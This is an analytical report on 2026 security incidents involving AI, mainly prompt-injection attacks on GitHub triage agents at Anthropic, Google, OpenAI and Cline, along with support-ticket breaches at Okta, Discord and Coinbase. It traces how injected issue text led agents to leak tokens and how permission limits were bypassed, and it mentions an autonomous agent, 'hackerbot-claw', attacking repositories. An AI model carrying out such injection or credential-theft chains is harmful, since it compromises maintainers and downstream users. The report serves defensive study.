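AI models can differ sharply in their ability to turn known software flaws into working exploits, which ExploitGym tests. In *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, simonw quotes results in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks, GPT-5.5 on 120 and GPT-5.4 on 54, while every other combination of model and agent software succeeded on fewer than 15. Claude Opus 4.7 did worse than the older Opus 4.6. A company that judges its exposure by last month's model may therefore be badly wrong, as it would have been on the evening Opus 5 came out.

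### Did AI or the login design make the breach possible?

According to Сизов, Matt Fredrikson, who runs the AI security company Gray Swan, told TechCrunch that AI tools costing $200 a month now let anyone break into a company like OpenAI. Fredrikson doesn't think OpenAI has been careless lately, so he concludes that the same could happen to any company.

Trent thinks this lets OpenAI off too lightly. He says the model solved one technical problem in a plan that people had made, and that the attack would have stopped at the forum if OpenAI had kept community logins separate from staff work accounts. But he accepts that AI has drastically reduced the effort needed to turn a known flaw into an attack, which used to take a specialist weeks.

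Trent has the better explanation of why this became a breach of OpenAI. Without Opus 5, the researchers would probably have needed longer, but the forum flaw had been public since May and a skilled person could have written the exploit by hand. The failure of Opus 4.8 is weaker evidence that they needed Opus 5 than it seems, because the team had spent less than two days on the problem when the new model arrived. The Chrome project suggests that an older model with enough human help might eventually have succeeded.

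Fredrikson's "anyone" is also an overstatement. Hacktron describes its staff as top competitors in hacking contests and experienced attackers-for-hire, and they had the idea about the login before any model wrote any of the exploit. A beginner with the same subscription might well have got no further than the forum, and perhaps not even that far.

AI matters more to how often such things will happen. A two-month delay between publishing a flaw and installing a fix was less dangerous when few people could write an exploit in that time. It is far more dangerous when an exploit takes three hours to write, and a lab cannot shorten the delay alone when the faulty component belongs to a supplier's supplier. Brockman has written that AI makes both old bugs and forgotten permissions easier to find and exploit. He was discussing another incident that month, in which OpenAI's own agents broke into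 the AI company Hugging Face by combining software flaws with people's account credentials. The Hacktron case also involved flaws in both software and permissions, although the researchers themselves seem to have found the weakness in the permissions.

Сизов also quotes a social media commentator who asked what a government could do if three people could do this. A government's hackers would have had no reason to file a report or to stop at a harmless proposal. OpenAI does not appear to have disclosed how long the login flaw existed before 25 July, or whether it has checked for signs that anyone else used it.

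## AI agents that sort public bug reports at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI

In the forum attack of July 2026, the researchers had to take over an employee's account before they could make a coding agent act on OpenAI's code. An attacker can skip that step with a triage agent, because the lab has already placed the agent in its repository and set it up to read what strangers write. Between 2025 and August 2026, researchers from five companies found ways for strangers to misuse such agents at Anthropic, Google or OpenAI. The best-documented real attack exploited the same weakness in early 2026 at Cline, a company that makes a coding tool built on the labs' models.

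### From a stranger's issue to a label

Popular projects on GitHub get more issues (GitHub's term for bug reports) than their maintainers can comfortably read. Proposed code changes add to the workload. Datadog, which sells monitoring software, receives nearly 10,000 a week from inside and outside the company, according to *When an AI agent came knocking*, by Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper. *PromptPwnd*, by Daelman, lists tasks that maintainers now give to AI, including labelling issues, summarising long threads, answering questions and drafting release notes.

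When a stranger opens an issue, GitHub starts a workflow, a list of automatic steps stored alongside the project's code. The steps run on a build runner, usually a temporary virtual machine. The workflow downloads the project's code, starts the agent, and either pastes the issue into the agent's prompt or tells the agent to fetch it. The model reads the stranger's text together with the maintainers' instructions, decides that the issue is, say, a bug report about logging in, and uses a tool to attach the matching label. Nobody approves the individual steps, because the workflow is meant to save people work.

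According to Microsoft, a build runner may hold credentials for GitHub, cloud services and the registries from which users download programs. Unlike a traditional workflow, which follows a fixed list of steps, an agent chooses its next step after reading text that comes partly from strangers.

*My Agentic Trust Issues* (Lisichkin, 2026) applies the programmer Simon Willison's idea of a "lethal trifecta" to these agents. An agent becomes dangerous when it has access to private data, reads untrusted text and can send information out, because an attacker can then use it to steal the data. The theft fails if any of the three is missing. An agent with no private data has nothing to steal, and an attacker can't instruct an agent that reads no untrusted text. An agent that can't send anything out may still read a password on the attacker's orders, but the attacker never sees it.

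Microsoft recommends that no AI workflow combine untrusted input, access to secrets, and the ability to change things or communicate with the outside. A triage agent on a public repository easily ends up with all three. It has to read strangers' text, and the machine it runs on holds at least the API key for the model. It can often leak secrets through the issue itself, because permission to edit or comment on an issue lets it publish them on a page that anyone can open.

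### Early findings at Google and Anthropic

Aikido Security, which sells tools for finding flaws in code, reported the problem in Google's Gemini CLI repository in 2025. Google's workflow stored the issue text in a variable instead of pasting it straight into a command. This protects against the older kind of attack, in which a computer mistakes text for a command, but it does not make the text safe for a model to read. The model still received the full text, and in Aikido's test it treated what a stranger had added as part of its task.

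The agent had access to the key for Google's Gemini models, a Google Cloud credential and a GitHub token, which a program uses in place of a password. The token could read and write in the repository. Daelman's team leaked test values through the issue and concluded that the same method could have exposed the cloud credential. Aikido calls this the first confirmed real-world demonstration of its kind. That somewhat overstates the result, because the team worked on a private copy of the repository and never accessed a valid Google token. But Google accepted the report and fixed the workflow within four days.

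Anthropic's Claude Code Action, which runs Claude inside GitHub workflows, had a stricter default rule that only people with write access can start the agent. The rule exempted GitHub Apps, which are automated accounts that usually belong to a connected service. But anyone can register an app and use it to open issues in public repositories where nobody has installed it. Anthropic had assumed that a project's administrators would have installed and approved any such app. RyotaK (2026), in *Poisoning Claude Code*, reported the flaw in January 2026 for the Japanese company GMO Flatt Security.

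In one of the action's two modes, no other check confirmed that the sender was a person. A stranger could therefore send text to an agent that Anthropic had designed for trusted input and get it to reveal credentials that Anthropic's server would exchange for write access to the repository. The most serious target was Claude Code Action's own repository, because other projects run its code automatically and a malicious change could have spread to all of them. The Hacker News notes that RyotaK proved the flaw only in his own test repositories and that there was no public sign that anyone had used it against a live target.

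RyotaK also found that Anthropic's example workflow for sorting issues disabled the check on who could start the agent, so any GitHub user could start it. Anthropic's documentation warned that this was risky and suitable only for agents with very limited permissions, such as permission to edit issues. RyotaK argues that even this permission is too much, because a stranger who obtained it could alter a trusted person's request before the agent read it, and the agent would treat the altered text as trusted. Many projects had copied the example and so had the same weakness.

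Anthropic fixed the exception for apps in four days. Fixing the other problems took until April, with several rounds of repairs and new bypasses. Among other changes, the agent now ignores text edited after the workflow started and no longer posts a public summary of its work by default. Anthropic also began removing credentials from the environment of programs that the agent starts.

Microsoft's researchers found that this last measure covered the tool Claude uses to run commands but not the one it uses to read files, so the agent could still read the Anthropic key and potentially other credentials on the machine. They showed this in a test environment and reported it on 29 April, and Anthropic blocked the access on 5 May. Anthropic had made the same kind of mistake with the apps, when it blocked the main way in and treated a second one as safe.

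### Why removing one credential did not protect Google

By April 2026, Google's triage workflow for Gemini CLI withheld the GitHub token from the agent because, according to a note in the workflow, the agent handled untrusted input. The precaution was perhaps a response to Aikido's report, which had shown the agent leaking that kind of token.

Withholding the token from the agent did not work because a second copy existed. An earlier step in the workflow had used the same token to download the project's code, and by default that step saves the token on the machine's disk. The agent could read files on that disk because its job required it.

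Lisichkin, of Pillar Security, traced what a thief could do next with the token. It did not give permission to change the code, but a thief could use it to start other automated jobs in the repository, one of which had that permission. The thief could influence what that job ran and so obtain a second, more powerful token. With that token, the thief could alter the main version of Gemini CLI, which more than 100,000 GitHub users had bookmarked.

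Google also had a detailed list of the commands the agent was allowed to run, as a further safeguard. But the software ignored this list in the mode that approves every action automatically, with no person watching, and the triage workflow used that mode.

Pillar got the agent on the live repository of Draco, another Google project, to publish real credentials, then immediately blanked the text and told Google. It demonstrated the full takeover of Gemini CLI on a copy in its own GitHub organisation, after loosening the instructions that Google had given the model, so that test does not show that the original instructions would have failed there. But the Draco workflow came from the same template and did fail, so Google could hardly have relied on the wording of its instructions for protection.

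According to Pillar's timeline, the company reported the Draco leak on 16 April, and Google disabled the workflow in several repositories the next day. Pillar submitted the Gemini CLI takeover on 20 April, and Google published the corrected software on 24 April, eight days after the first report. This conflicts with Pillar's summary, where the company writes that Google patched the flaw two days after the report. The software now enforces the command list in automatic mode too.

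At least eight other Google repositories used the vulnerable workflow. Pillar found that Google's published examples and best-practices page had also spread the pattern to outside projects, as Anthropic's example had. The settings a lab chooses for such a template affect the security of many projects whose owners will never check them.

### Novee's findings at all three labs

In late July 2026, Novee Security disclosed flaws in the agents of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and its researcher Elad Meged presented the full attacks at the Black Hat security conference in August. *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* (Witts, 2026) reports that Meged tested each agent against its maker's own repository with default settings, so the labs could not blame a customer's careless setup. In all three agents, one part of the software marked something as safe, and a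 later part used it with more authority than the first part's check had allowed for.

Meged found three flaws at Anthropic, each after the company had patched the previous one. In the first, a filter with 23 checks passed an instruction as harmless, but the program that received the instruction interpreted it differently and ran the attacker's code. Anthropic then removed the agent's general ability to run commands. The agent could still read files, including some that contained credentials, without approval because Claude Code classified reading as safe. The third flaw was in a list of websites that the agent could contact without approval. Strangers can publish on at least one of those sites, and Meged used it to get the data out.

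SC Media reports that the first of these flaws could have exposed access tokens and allowed changes to the repository. The website flaw affected Claude Code from version 0.2.54 until version 2.1.163, according to *CVE-2026-54316*, an entry by the Croatian security agency CERT.hr. The repairs took about three months in all.

Google's Gemini CLI removed secrets from the part of the program where the agent ran, but the part that launched the agent still held them, and the agent could read them there. The program also trusted settings in the project's folder, even when no person was present to confirm that the folder was safe. Either weakness defeated the intended separation between the agent and the secrets. Here too, an attacker could have stolen credentials and altered the software that users install.

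Google had already fixed the flaw Novee found before it became public. Its advisory of 24 April covered both Pillar's and Novee's reports, and both companies cite the maximum severity score of 10. The two scores are best read as referring to a single incident that the two teams had approached differently. Besides patching the flaw, Google changed how Gemini CLI determines what to trust when it runs unattended.

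OpenAI's workflow had the most careful design of the three. In the first pass, an agent with few privileges read the stranger's issue, and in the second, a more privileged agent acted on the result. But both agents used the same working folder, so the first could leave an instruction file there that the second loaded as if OpenAI had written it. OpenAI had checked the first agent's answer but not the other files it left behind. The company has since moved the two passes into isolated jobs. Underhill (2026), in *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents*, adds that OpenAI now documents the instruction file as untrusted, and that other organisations with similar two-pass workflows may still be exposed.

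The severity scores in the table use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10.

| Finding | Severity | Time to a fix | Where the researchers showed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aikido on Gemini CLI, 2025 | No score given | Four days | Private copy with test credentials |
| RyotaK on Claude Code Action, January 2026 | 7.8 | Four days for the app flaw, until April for related ones | His own test repositories |
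| Pillar on Gemini CLI, April 2026 | 10 | Eight days | Leak on the live Draco repository, takeover on a copy |
| Microsoft on Claude Code Action, April 2026 | No score given | Six days | Its own test environment |
| Novee on Claude Code, August 2026 | No score reported | Three patches over about three months | Anthropic's own repository |
| Novee on Gemini CLI, August 2026 | 10 | Fixed in April, before disclosure | Google's own repository |
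| Novee on Codex, August 2026 | No score reported | Fixed before disclosure | OpenAI's own repository |

None of these teams reported gaining access to model weights. The main risk was that attackers could tamper with software that runs on programmers' computers, often with access to their files and passwords. Those programmers include the labs' own staff, so a poisoned release of a lab's coding agent could enter the lab through an engineer's routine update, although nobody has demonstrated this.

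PointGuard AI's *GitHub Issues Turn AI Coding Agents Against CI/CD* (CI/CD is the automatic building and publishing of software) says that nobody had confirmed widespread exploitation of Novee's findings when they came out. Attackers were trying the general method, however. Microsoft began its research after it saw injected instructions, some of them invisible to a person viewing the page, in public repositories that used several companies' agents.

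### The unauthorised Cline release

Cline's maintainers added a triage agent on 21 December 2025. It ran Claude through Anthropic's GitHub action and could run commands it chose itself. Any GitHub user could start it by opening an issue. Adnan Khan, an independent security researcher, noticed the danger within days. In *Clinejection*, Khan (2026) says an attacker could have exploited the agent and then published malicious versions of Cline, whose makers had recently celebrated five million installations.

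The maintainers had restricted the triage job so that it could read the code but not change it, and it did not hold the credentials for publishing releases. But it shared stored files with the job that builds a new test version every night, which did hold those credentials (Willison, 2026). Someone who controlled the triage agent could leave altered files in the shared storage for the nightly job to use. Cline published test and finished versions under the same identities, so a credential stolen from the nightly job also worked for the releases that ordinary users install.

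Khan reported this on 1 January 2026 through GitHub's private reporting system and by email. He followed up on 8 January, wrote to Cline's chief executive on X on 18 January, and emailed the company's security address again on 7 February. He received only an automatic ticket number. He published his findings on 9 February, and Cline removed the vulnerable workflow within about half an hour. The agent had been open to attack for 50 days, and Cline had Khan's report for 39 of them.

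*Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (Bargury, 2026) reports that an unknown account had already used the flaw to attack Cline's repository on 28 January, twelve days before Khan's article. Bargury discovered this by recovering a deleted issue from a public archive. The issue's text closely followed Khan's own test. Khan had tested on a copy of Cline's repository, but he had left the copy public, and his attempts had been visible there since 2 January. The attacker probably found them by watching his activity on GitHub.

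This weakens the argument that Khan's publication caused the breach, though his public test copy probably helped the attacker. Aikido had kept its copy of Gemini CLI private, which has no drawback. Khan's case for publishing also looks stronger in hindsight, because staying silent protected only the attacker, and Cline acted at once when the article appeared.

Cline then tried to replace all its publishing credentials but deleted the wrong token for npm, the registry from which programmers download its command-line tool. Cline's *Postmortem* (2026) says that the company checked a management page that showed no active tokens, and that the exposed token did not appear there. On 10 February an anonymous emailer told Khan that they held working Cline credentials. Khan told Cline, which replied the next day that it had revoked everything.

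The exposed token still worked on 17 February, when someone used it at 3:26 a.m. Pacific time to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool. According to GitHub Advisory Database's *Unauthorized npm publish of cline@2.3.0 with modified postinstall script* (2026), the tool was unchanged, but installing it also installed OpenClaw, an AI agent that runs on the user's computer. Cline published a clean version at 11:23 a.m. and marked the bad one as withdrawn at 11:30, about eight hours after it appeared.

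An outside security company, StepSecurity, detected the release much sooner, 14 minutes after publication, according to its report in AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*. StepSecurity found that a user account had published this version by hand, without the cryptographic record of origin that accompanied Cline's earlier, automatically published versions. A registry or customer that required this record would have rejected the release automatically.

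The Hacker News (2026) gives StepSecurity's count of roughly 4,000 downloads, which is plausible because the tool had around 90,000 downloads a week, or about 4,300 in eight hours. The number of victims may differ, since automated machines also download packages and one person may download a package several times. The Next Web's *A single GitHub issue could have hijacked Anthropic’s own Claude Code action* reports the number as roughly 4,000 developer systems, which the download count cannot support.

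The official advisory rates the incident as low in severity. OpenClaw is not malware, and Henrik Plate of the security company Endor Labs notes that the installation did not start its background service. Bargury argues that the incident should have the highest possible rating. The low rating reflects the harm to users who installed version 2.3.0, which was small only because the intruder chose a mild payload. Bargury is judging what the intruder could have done with the same access, such as stealing passwords from thousands of programmers' machines.

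Nobody has publicly identified that person. Bargury is highly confident that the January attacker was a bounty hunter giving a demonstration, because the same account had tried a different attack on a repository that New Relic, a software company, had set up for such testing. That explains the mild payload. The link between the January attack and the February release is circumstantial, however. Even if the January attack was a test, Cline had not invited it, and Cline's users had no say in it.

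Cline admitted to Khan that its response time had been unacceptable. It has replaced the stored npm token with a method in which GitHub authenticates each release, so there should be no long-lived publishing token left to steal. Plate adds that maintainers who make this change must also disable the old kind of token.

### When Claude refused

A few days after the Cline release, an account called hackerbot-claw began attacking public repositories. It described itself as an autonomous research agent running on Claude Opus 4.5. Sharma's *hackerbot-claw* (2026) counts at least seven targets between 21 February and 2 March, including projects from Microsoft and Datadog. Most of the attacks used older weaknesses in workflows, and several succeeded. In the worst attack, the intruder took over the repository of Trivy, a widely used security scanner, and deleted years of releases.

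One target, the ambient-code/platform project, used Claude to review proposed changes. The attacker replaced the project's standing instructions for Claude with text telling it to make an unauthorised change and post a false approval. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recognised the trick, refused, and warned the maintainers not to accept the proposal. The attacker tried again with instructions disguised as ordinary project policy, and Claude refused again. The second review took 89 seconds and cost $0.39.

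Pillar Security considers this the only control in the campaign that stopped an attack as it happened. The defences of a Claude-based agent may also have done so when they blocked an attempted prompt injection in one of Datadog's repositories, according to sysdesign-wiki's summary of Datadog's account.

The refusals show that training can make a model notice hostile instructions, even in a file the workflow instructs it to trust. But they don't show that training kept the project safe, because, as Sharma points out, the workflow allowed Claude only to view proposals, list issues and post comments. If Claude had followed the attacker's instructions, it might have posted the false approval, but it couldn't have changed the code.

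Claude Opus 4.5 did worse, following Khan's injected instructions in every attempt on his copy of Cline. Sonnet 4.6 is newer, so training may have improved, but the injected texts also differed, and an order to vandalise a project is easier to recognise as an attack than a request that resembles normal work. In April, Microsoft got a Claude model to disclose a key even though the model had been trained not to reveal credentials. Lisichkin reports that Google's agent refused five researchers who openly asked for secrets but then complied with Pillar's text.

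An attacker can also keep trying. If each injected instruction has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 works is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Real attempts are not independent, and a maintainer may notice a hundred strange issues. But a public project's workflow is public, and the labs sell access to the same models, so an attacker can practise on a private copy and send only the text that worked. Microsoft thinks one attacker it observed was using a copied repository in this way.

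### Limiting what the agent can reach

Limits on access also failed in these cases. Google's list of permitted commands did not apply, Anthropic's filter parsed an instruction incorrectly, and Cline's restricted job shared storage with a more privileged one. RyotaK says he has reported around 50 ways to get past Claude Code's permission system and run commands. Someone who compared only the number of failures might well prefer to rely on the model rather than on access limits.

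After a failure, a lab can correct a limit enforced in code and test the fix, as Google could when researchers showed that Gemini CLI ignored its command list. No lab can test an agent against every sentence a stranger might write. A limit in code also holds however persuasive the text is, if it is actually enforced. Lisichkin concludes that secrets must be out of the agent's reach by design, and that hiding them from one view is not enough. Evidence from Google supports this, since its engineers had already seen the danger and removed the credential from the obvious place.

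Filters for dangerous requests are the weakest kind of limit, because they have to predict how another program will interpret the text. Removing the agent's ability to carry out such requests is safer. An agent that only labels issues needs to return just one word from a fixed list. A separate job, running on a different machine that shares no files with the agent's, can check that the word is on the list and apply the label. If a stranger takes full control of the agent, the result is a wrong label, which a maintainer can correct in seconds. OpenAI's repaired workflow comes close to this arrangement.

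These restrictions make the agent somewhat less useful. An agent that cannot run code cannot reproduce a bug, and one that cannot comment cannot ask the user for a missing version number. A project that wants those abilities can have a maintainer read the issue before starting a more capable agent. The maintainer may still miss hidden instructions, so the more capable agent also needs to run on a machine that has no publishing credentials.

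Training is still useful as a second layer. It stops crude attempts with almost no overhead, and as the ambient-code case shows, a model that recognises an attack can warn people about it, which withholding a permission does not achieve. Microsoft gives the same role to written instructions, in which maintainers can tell the model to treat everything in an issue as data and refuse any other task.

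The agent's API key is a hard secret to remove because the agent needs it to use its model. RyotaK considers this alone a reason not to let strangers start Claude Code Action. Microsoft advises projects to use a separate key for each workflow and to watch for unusual use. If the triage key also has a low spending limit and gives access to nothing else, a thief gets only a small amount of computing time before someone cancels the key.

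## Support contractors, software vendors and stored tickets

Support tickets build up in an archive after staff answer them. An attacker who gets into the archive can read what thousands of users sent, without sending anything harmful. Programmers attach logs and screenshots to document a fault, and a user appealing against an age restriction may send a photo of a passport. Some logs also contain working credentials that neither the user nor the support agent noticed.

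More people can read support tickets than most users probably expect. OpenAI has five customer support vendors, and programs that move or update tickets automatically have logins too. An intruder needs only one of these logins, and it may belong to a company the user has never heard of.

### Breaches through suppliers to OpenAI and Anthropic

No AI lab appears to have announced a breach at its support provider in 2026. The closest published case dates from November 2025, when an attacker stole data about OpenAI's users from Mixpanel, a web analytics company. OpenAI had used Mixpanel to study activity on the website where developers manage their access to its models.

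According to OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025), Mixpanel discovered the intrusion on 9 November and gave OpenAI a copy of the stolen data on 25 November. OpenAI told the public the next day. Its notice originally described the victims as users of the API, which lets other companies' programs use OpenAI's models. Techzine's *OpenAI sees API data breach via Mixpanel hack* reported that the incident did not affect ChatGPT users. On 19 December OpenAI corrected its notice to add a limited number of ChatGPT users who had submitted help centre tickets or logged in to the developer website. It says it had notified them at the same time as everyone else.

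The data could include a user's name, email address, approximate location, browser and operating system, the website they had come from, and their account or organisation ID. OpenAI does not list the text of tickets or their attachments, so the attacker apparently got the contact details of people who had filed tickets but not what they had written. OpenAI says the attacker got no passwords, session tokens, payment details or identity documents. It warned of phishing, since a message that contains a customer's real account ID looks more credible.

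Mixpanel did not answer support tickets, so a lab that reviewed only its support vendors would have missed Mixpanel. OpenAI has stopped using the company and says it is reviewing its other suppliers more closely. A new analytics supplier would hold the same data unless OpenAI stops sharing names and email addresses, which aren't needed to count page visits.

Anthropic had a more serious intrusion through outside software in October 2026. *앤트로픽서 국내 기업 계정 100여 건 유출* (서 and 최, 2026) reports that Cathedral, an American security startup, used a flaw in that software to enter Anthropic's internal systems on 8 October. Cathedral belonged to Anthropic's programme for outside security researchers, but Anthropic says it broke the rules, partly by not disclosing everything it had done. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) adds that Cathedral used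 AI agents and took less than 12 hours.

Anthropic noticed the access on 10 October and closed it that day. Cathedral has confirmed in writing that it deleted the data, which included names, email addresses, account IDs, and usage and spending figures for about 100 South Korean business accounts. AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026), a news summary, reports that the researchers also reached meeting notes, details of pay and job offers, and Slack messages. It also reports that, according to Anthropic, they did not access customers' conversations with Claude, source code or model weights. If so, Anthropic's segmentation protected the weights but not staff messages. An intruder also reached staff messages at OpenAI in 2023.

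*앤트로픽, 정보 유출 인지 21일 뒤 신고* (2026) reports that Anthropic took 21 days to notify South Korea's privacy regulator and 28 days to notify customers. South Korean law generally allows 72 hours for each, counted from when a company learns of a data leak, so Anthropic might argue that it discovered the intrusion before it knew whose data was involved. Whether or not that argument holds, customers had no reason for four weeks to be suspicious of a message that mentioned their account details. The regulator opened a formal investigation on 10 November.

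### Live sessions in Okta's support files

The 2023 breach of Okta, which sells login systems to other companies, shows what an intruder can do with support tickets. Okta is not an AI lab, nor are Discord and Coinbase, discussed next, but its support staff routinely asked customers for the same kind of browser recording that OpenAI may request when its website malfunctions.

Such a recording, called a HAR file, lets support staff replay the fault, but it can also contain session tokens. A website gives the browser a session token after a successful login so that the user doesn't have to enter a password on every page. A thief with a valid token usually needs neither the password nor the code from the user's phone, because the user has already supplied both. Thieves also steal session tokens for AI accounts. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic locks out Claude users after infostealers hijack login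 sessions*, describes how Anthropic had to lock customers out of their accounts after malware on their computers stole their sessions.

Okta's chief security officer, David Bradbury, reported that an intruder had access to files from 134 customers, less than 1% of the total, between 28 September and 17 October 2023 (*Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support Case Management System*, 2023). The intruder used tokens from some of these files to hijack the sessions of five customers.

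The intruder used a service account, a login meant for software, that could view and update support cases. An employee had signed in to a personal Google profile in the browser of a work laptop, and the service account's password had been saved to that Google account. Okta thinks an attacker most likely broke into the Google account or one of the employee's personal devices.

Okta had already tightened its rules for outside support firms the year before. Okta (2022) announced that these firms' technology had to be as secure as its own, that they had to work on Okta-owned devices, and that it had introduced finer control over access to support systems. Those rules were sensible, but in 2023 the password leaked through one of Okta's own employees, on a laptop that Okta managed. A lab that guards only against leaks through contractors could likewise be exposed through its own staff.

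Customers found the breach before Okta did, as this timeline from Bradbury's account shows.

| Date in 2023 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 29 September | The password manager company 1Password reports suspicious activity, and Okta suspects malware or phishing at 1Password |
| 2 October | BeyondTrust, a security company, reports suspicious activity |
| 12 October | A third customer does the same |
| 13 October | BeyondTrust gives Okta an internet address that the intruder had used |
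| 16 October | Okta uses the address to identify the service account |
| 17 October | Okta disables the account and revokes the tokens in the files it knows about |
| 19 October | Okta finds more stolen files, revokes their tokens and alerts its customers |

Okta took 18 days from the first report to shut the intruder out. For 14 days of its investigation, it overlooked the downloads because its support system recorded them differently depending on how someone reached a file. The investigators had looked at files opened from within a case, but the intruder had used the general list of files.

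Okta's first guess also wasted a customer's time. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, says that Okta assured 1Password there had been no unauthorised access on its side, so 1Password began investigating the employee who had uploaded the file. BeyondTrust and Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, insisted that the source was Okta. A lab could easily misjudge a customer's report in the same way, because most customers who say their account was hijacked have probably lost a password or caught malware. But if several of them recently sent files to support, the lab needs to check its own ticket system. A contractor who sees only one ticket at a time is unlikely to notice that pattern.

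At the end of November, Okta disclosed that the intruder had also downloaded a report with the names and email addresses of all users of its customer support system, as The Record reported. Okta had missed this too, until staff recreated the intruder's reports and noticed that one stolen file was larger than the version from their initial investigation, according to Bradbury, whom Duo quotes. For 99.6% of the people listed, the only contact information was a name and an email address, according to CS Hub's *IOTW*. But many of them probably managed logins for their companies, which makes them attractive targets. Okta warned of an increased risk of phishing (TechTarget's *Okta*).

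Separating two systems gives little protection when one stores credentials for the other. Okta's first advisory, Bradbury's *Tracking Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support System* (2023), says that the support system was separate from the service that handles customers' logins, and that a second support system, for its Auth0 product, was unaffected. The intruder had no access to Okta's main service, but the tokens in the files still gave access to customers' accounts there.

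Okta responded by blocking personal Google profiles in the browser on work laptops and monitoring the support system more closely. It also tied administrators' sessions to their network location, so that an administrator has to log in again if the network changes, which makes a stolen token much less useful to someone elsewhere. In its closing statement, Okta said it was changing how it gives customers' administrators access to the help centre and how long it keeps data there, but it did not give the new period. Customers can now require a fresh identity check for high-impact actions and grant administrator rights only for as long as someone needs them.

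Okta's first advisory recommended that customers remove credentials and tokens from recordings before sharing them. The Pragmatic Engineer, a software newsletter, objected that Okta was shifting responsibility to its customers. The criticism is fair, because Okta had asked for the files and knew what its own tokens looked like, whereas a customer with a broken login system would have had to find them in a long technical recording. OpenAI's warning about browser logs has the same weakness, since it depends on every customer to follow it correctly every time.

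### Identity documents at Discord and bribed agents at Coinbase

Discord, a chat service, used outside support staff to review appeals from users it had judged too young. Discord's *Update on a Security Incident Involving Third-Party Customer Service* (2025) says about 70,000 users may have had photos of their government IDs exposed. The hackers could also have seen messages to support, contact details, purchase histories and the last four digits of payment cards. They claimed to have more than 2.1 million IDs, but they wanted a ransom, which gave them a reason to exaggerate.

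It is not publicly known how the hackers got in. Discord blamed 5CA, a customer service company. According to SecurityWeek's *Customer Service Firm 5CA Denies Responsibility for Discord Data Breach*, 5CA said that its systems were not hacked, that it never handled government IDs for Discord, and that human error may have been to blame. Zendesk, whose ticket software the hackers reportedly targeted, also denied a breach of its systems. Discord cut off the customer service provider's access to its ticketing system, so a contractor's login to that system is a plausible but unproven route.

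Discord also used an age-check service, k-ID, which was not involved in the breach. *Discord Security Incident* (Allen, 2025), written for the organisation that certified k-ID, says that k-ID never stores ID documents, so a break-in there would have found no archive of IDs to steal. A lab that asks users to prove their age or identity can also delete each document once it has an answer. However, appeals by ticket may create a second collection of documents, which the design of the main age check does not protect.

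*Protecting Our Customers* (2025), by the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, says that criminals bribed the company's overseas support agents to copy customer data. Coinbase's letter to customers, *Notice of Data Breach*, says the agents took names, addresses, partly masked bank details, images of identity documents, and account balances, but no passwords. Criminals then used such details to pose as Coinbase staff and persuade customers to send them money. Coinbase refused to pay a $20 million ransom and offered the same sum as a reward for information leading to the attackers' arrest and conviction.

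In a filing with the American securities regulator, which Thrunt reproduces, Coinbase says that the agents collected information from systems they needed for their jobs. Checking their logins would therefore have found nothing wrong. White, who writes a newsletter on the cryptocurrency industry, quotes another passage, in which Coinbase says its monitoring had caught staff opening data without a business need in the months before the ransom demand. The monitoring identified the culprits, but only after they had taken the data. Bloomberg Tax's *Coinbase Sued Over Bribed Workers’ Disclosure of User Data* (2025) reports that Coinbase expected to spend $180 million to $400 million on repairs and reimbursements. In December 2025 its chief executive announced the arrest of a former agent in India, according to Bloomberg Government's *Coinbase Says Former Agent Arrested In India Over Exchange Hack*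 (2025).

TaskUs, one of the companies drawn into the Coinbase case, is also one of OpenAI's support vendors. Fortune (2025) reports that Coinbase customers sued TaskUs for negligence, which the company denies. It also cites an unnamed person who said the hackers had targeted other outsourcing firms, sometimes successfully. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that anyone took OpenAI's data. But a support agent who sells one client's records may be willing to sell another's, and a lab has less control over a contractor's hiring and pay than over its own.

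Fraudsters have less reason to target a lab's ordinary users than Coinbase's customers, who held money that a thief could persuade them to transfer within minutes. An ordinary chatbot subscriber has nothing comparable in their account. The lab's business customers, whose accounts may contain confidential work, and its own employees are more attractive targets. A government that wanted to target either group could afford bribes too large to be worthwhile for a fraudster.

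### Keeping less and limiting each login

By deleting tickets sooner, a lab can reduce what a thief finds. Identity documents are the easiest case, since the lab can keep a record that the user passed the check and delete the photo. Engineers do use old tickets to recognise a returning fault, and OpenAI turns support conversations into tests for its AI agent. Both uses are usually still possible if the lab deletes attachments soon after closing a case and keeps only the text, with names removed. Legal disputes may require an exception for particular tickets.

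Short retention does little to protect session tokens, because they are most dangerous when fresh. Okta's intruder used tokens from recent cases. The lab therefore has to remove tokens at upload, before any support agent or vendor can open the file, and ideally in the user's browser so that they never reach the lab. A lab knows the format of its own keys and tokens, so a program can look for them and revoke any it finds. The program will miss some secrets, such as a password visible in a screenshot or a key to another company's service. It may also occasionally delete something an engineer needed, but asking the customer for a second recording is a minor inconvenience compared with a hijacked account.

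Bribed agents pose a different problem because they have a legitimate reason to read tickets. The lab can let an agent open a customer's record only while the customer has an open case assigned to that agent, and block archive-wide searches and exports. If an agent closes 40 tickets a day and can see no other records, leaking 1,000 records would take 25 working days, whereas an agent with a general search tool might copy them in an afternoon. The same rule applies to software. Okta's service account could view and update support cases, which rarely requires downloading a list of every user.

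These limits slow agents down when a customer has written before under another address, or when a fault affects many accounts at once. In such cases, a supervisor can grant wider access for a few hours, with a record of who asked and why. Coinbase has added monitoring and insider-threat detection at its support sites and is opening a support centre in the United States. Moving the work there may make supervision easier, but it does not by itself stop agents from looking up customers they are not helping.

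The most dangerous power a support agent can have is to reset an account, for example by changing its email address or removing its second login factor. An attacker can get an account reset by bribing an agent or posing as a locked-out customer. Stolen tickets make posing as a customer easier, because companies often identify callers by their contact details, recent purchases or the last digits of a card, all of which the Discord breach exposed. Discord and Coinbase also lost internal documents, which in Coinbase's case were about its customer service and account management systems. An impostor could use such documents to learn what agents expect to hear.

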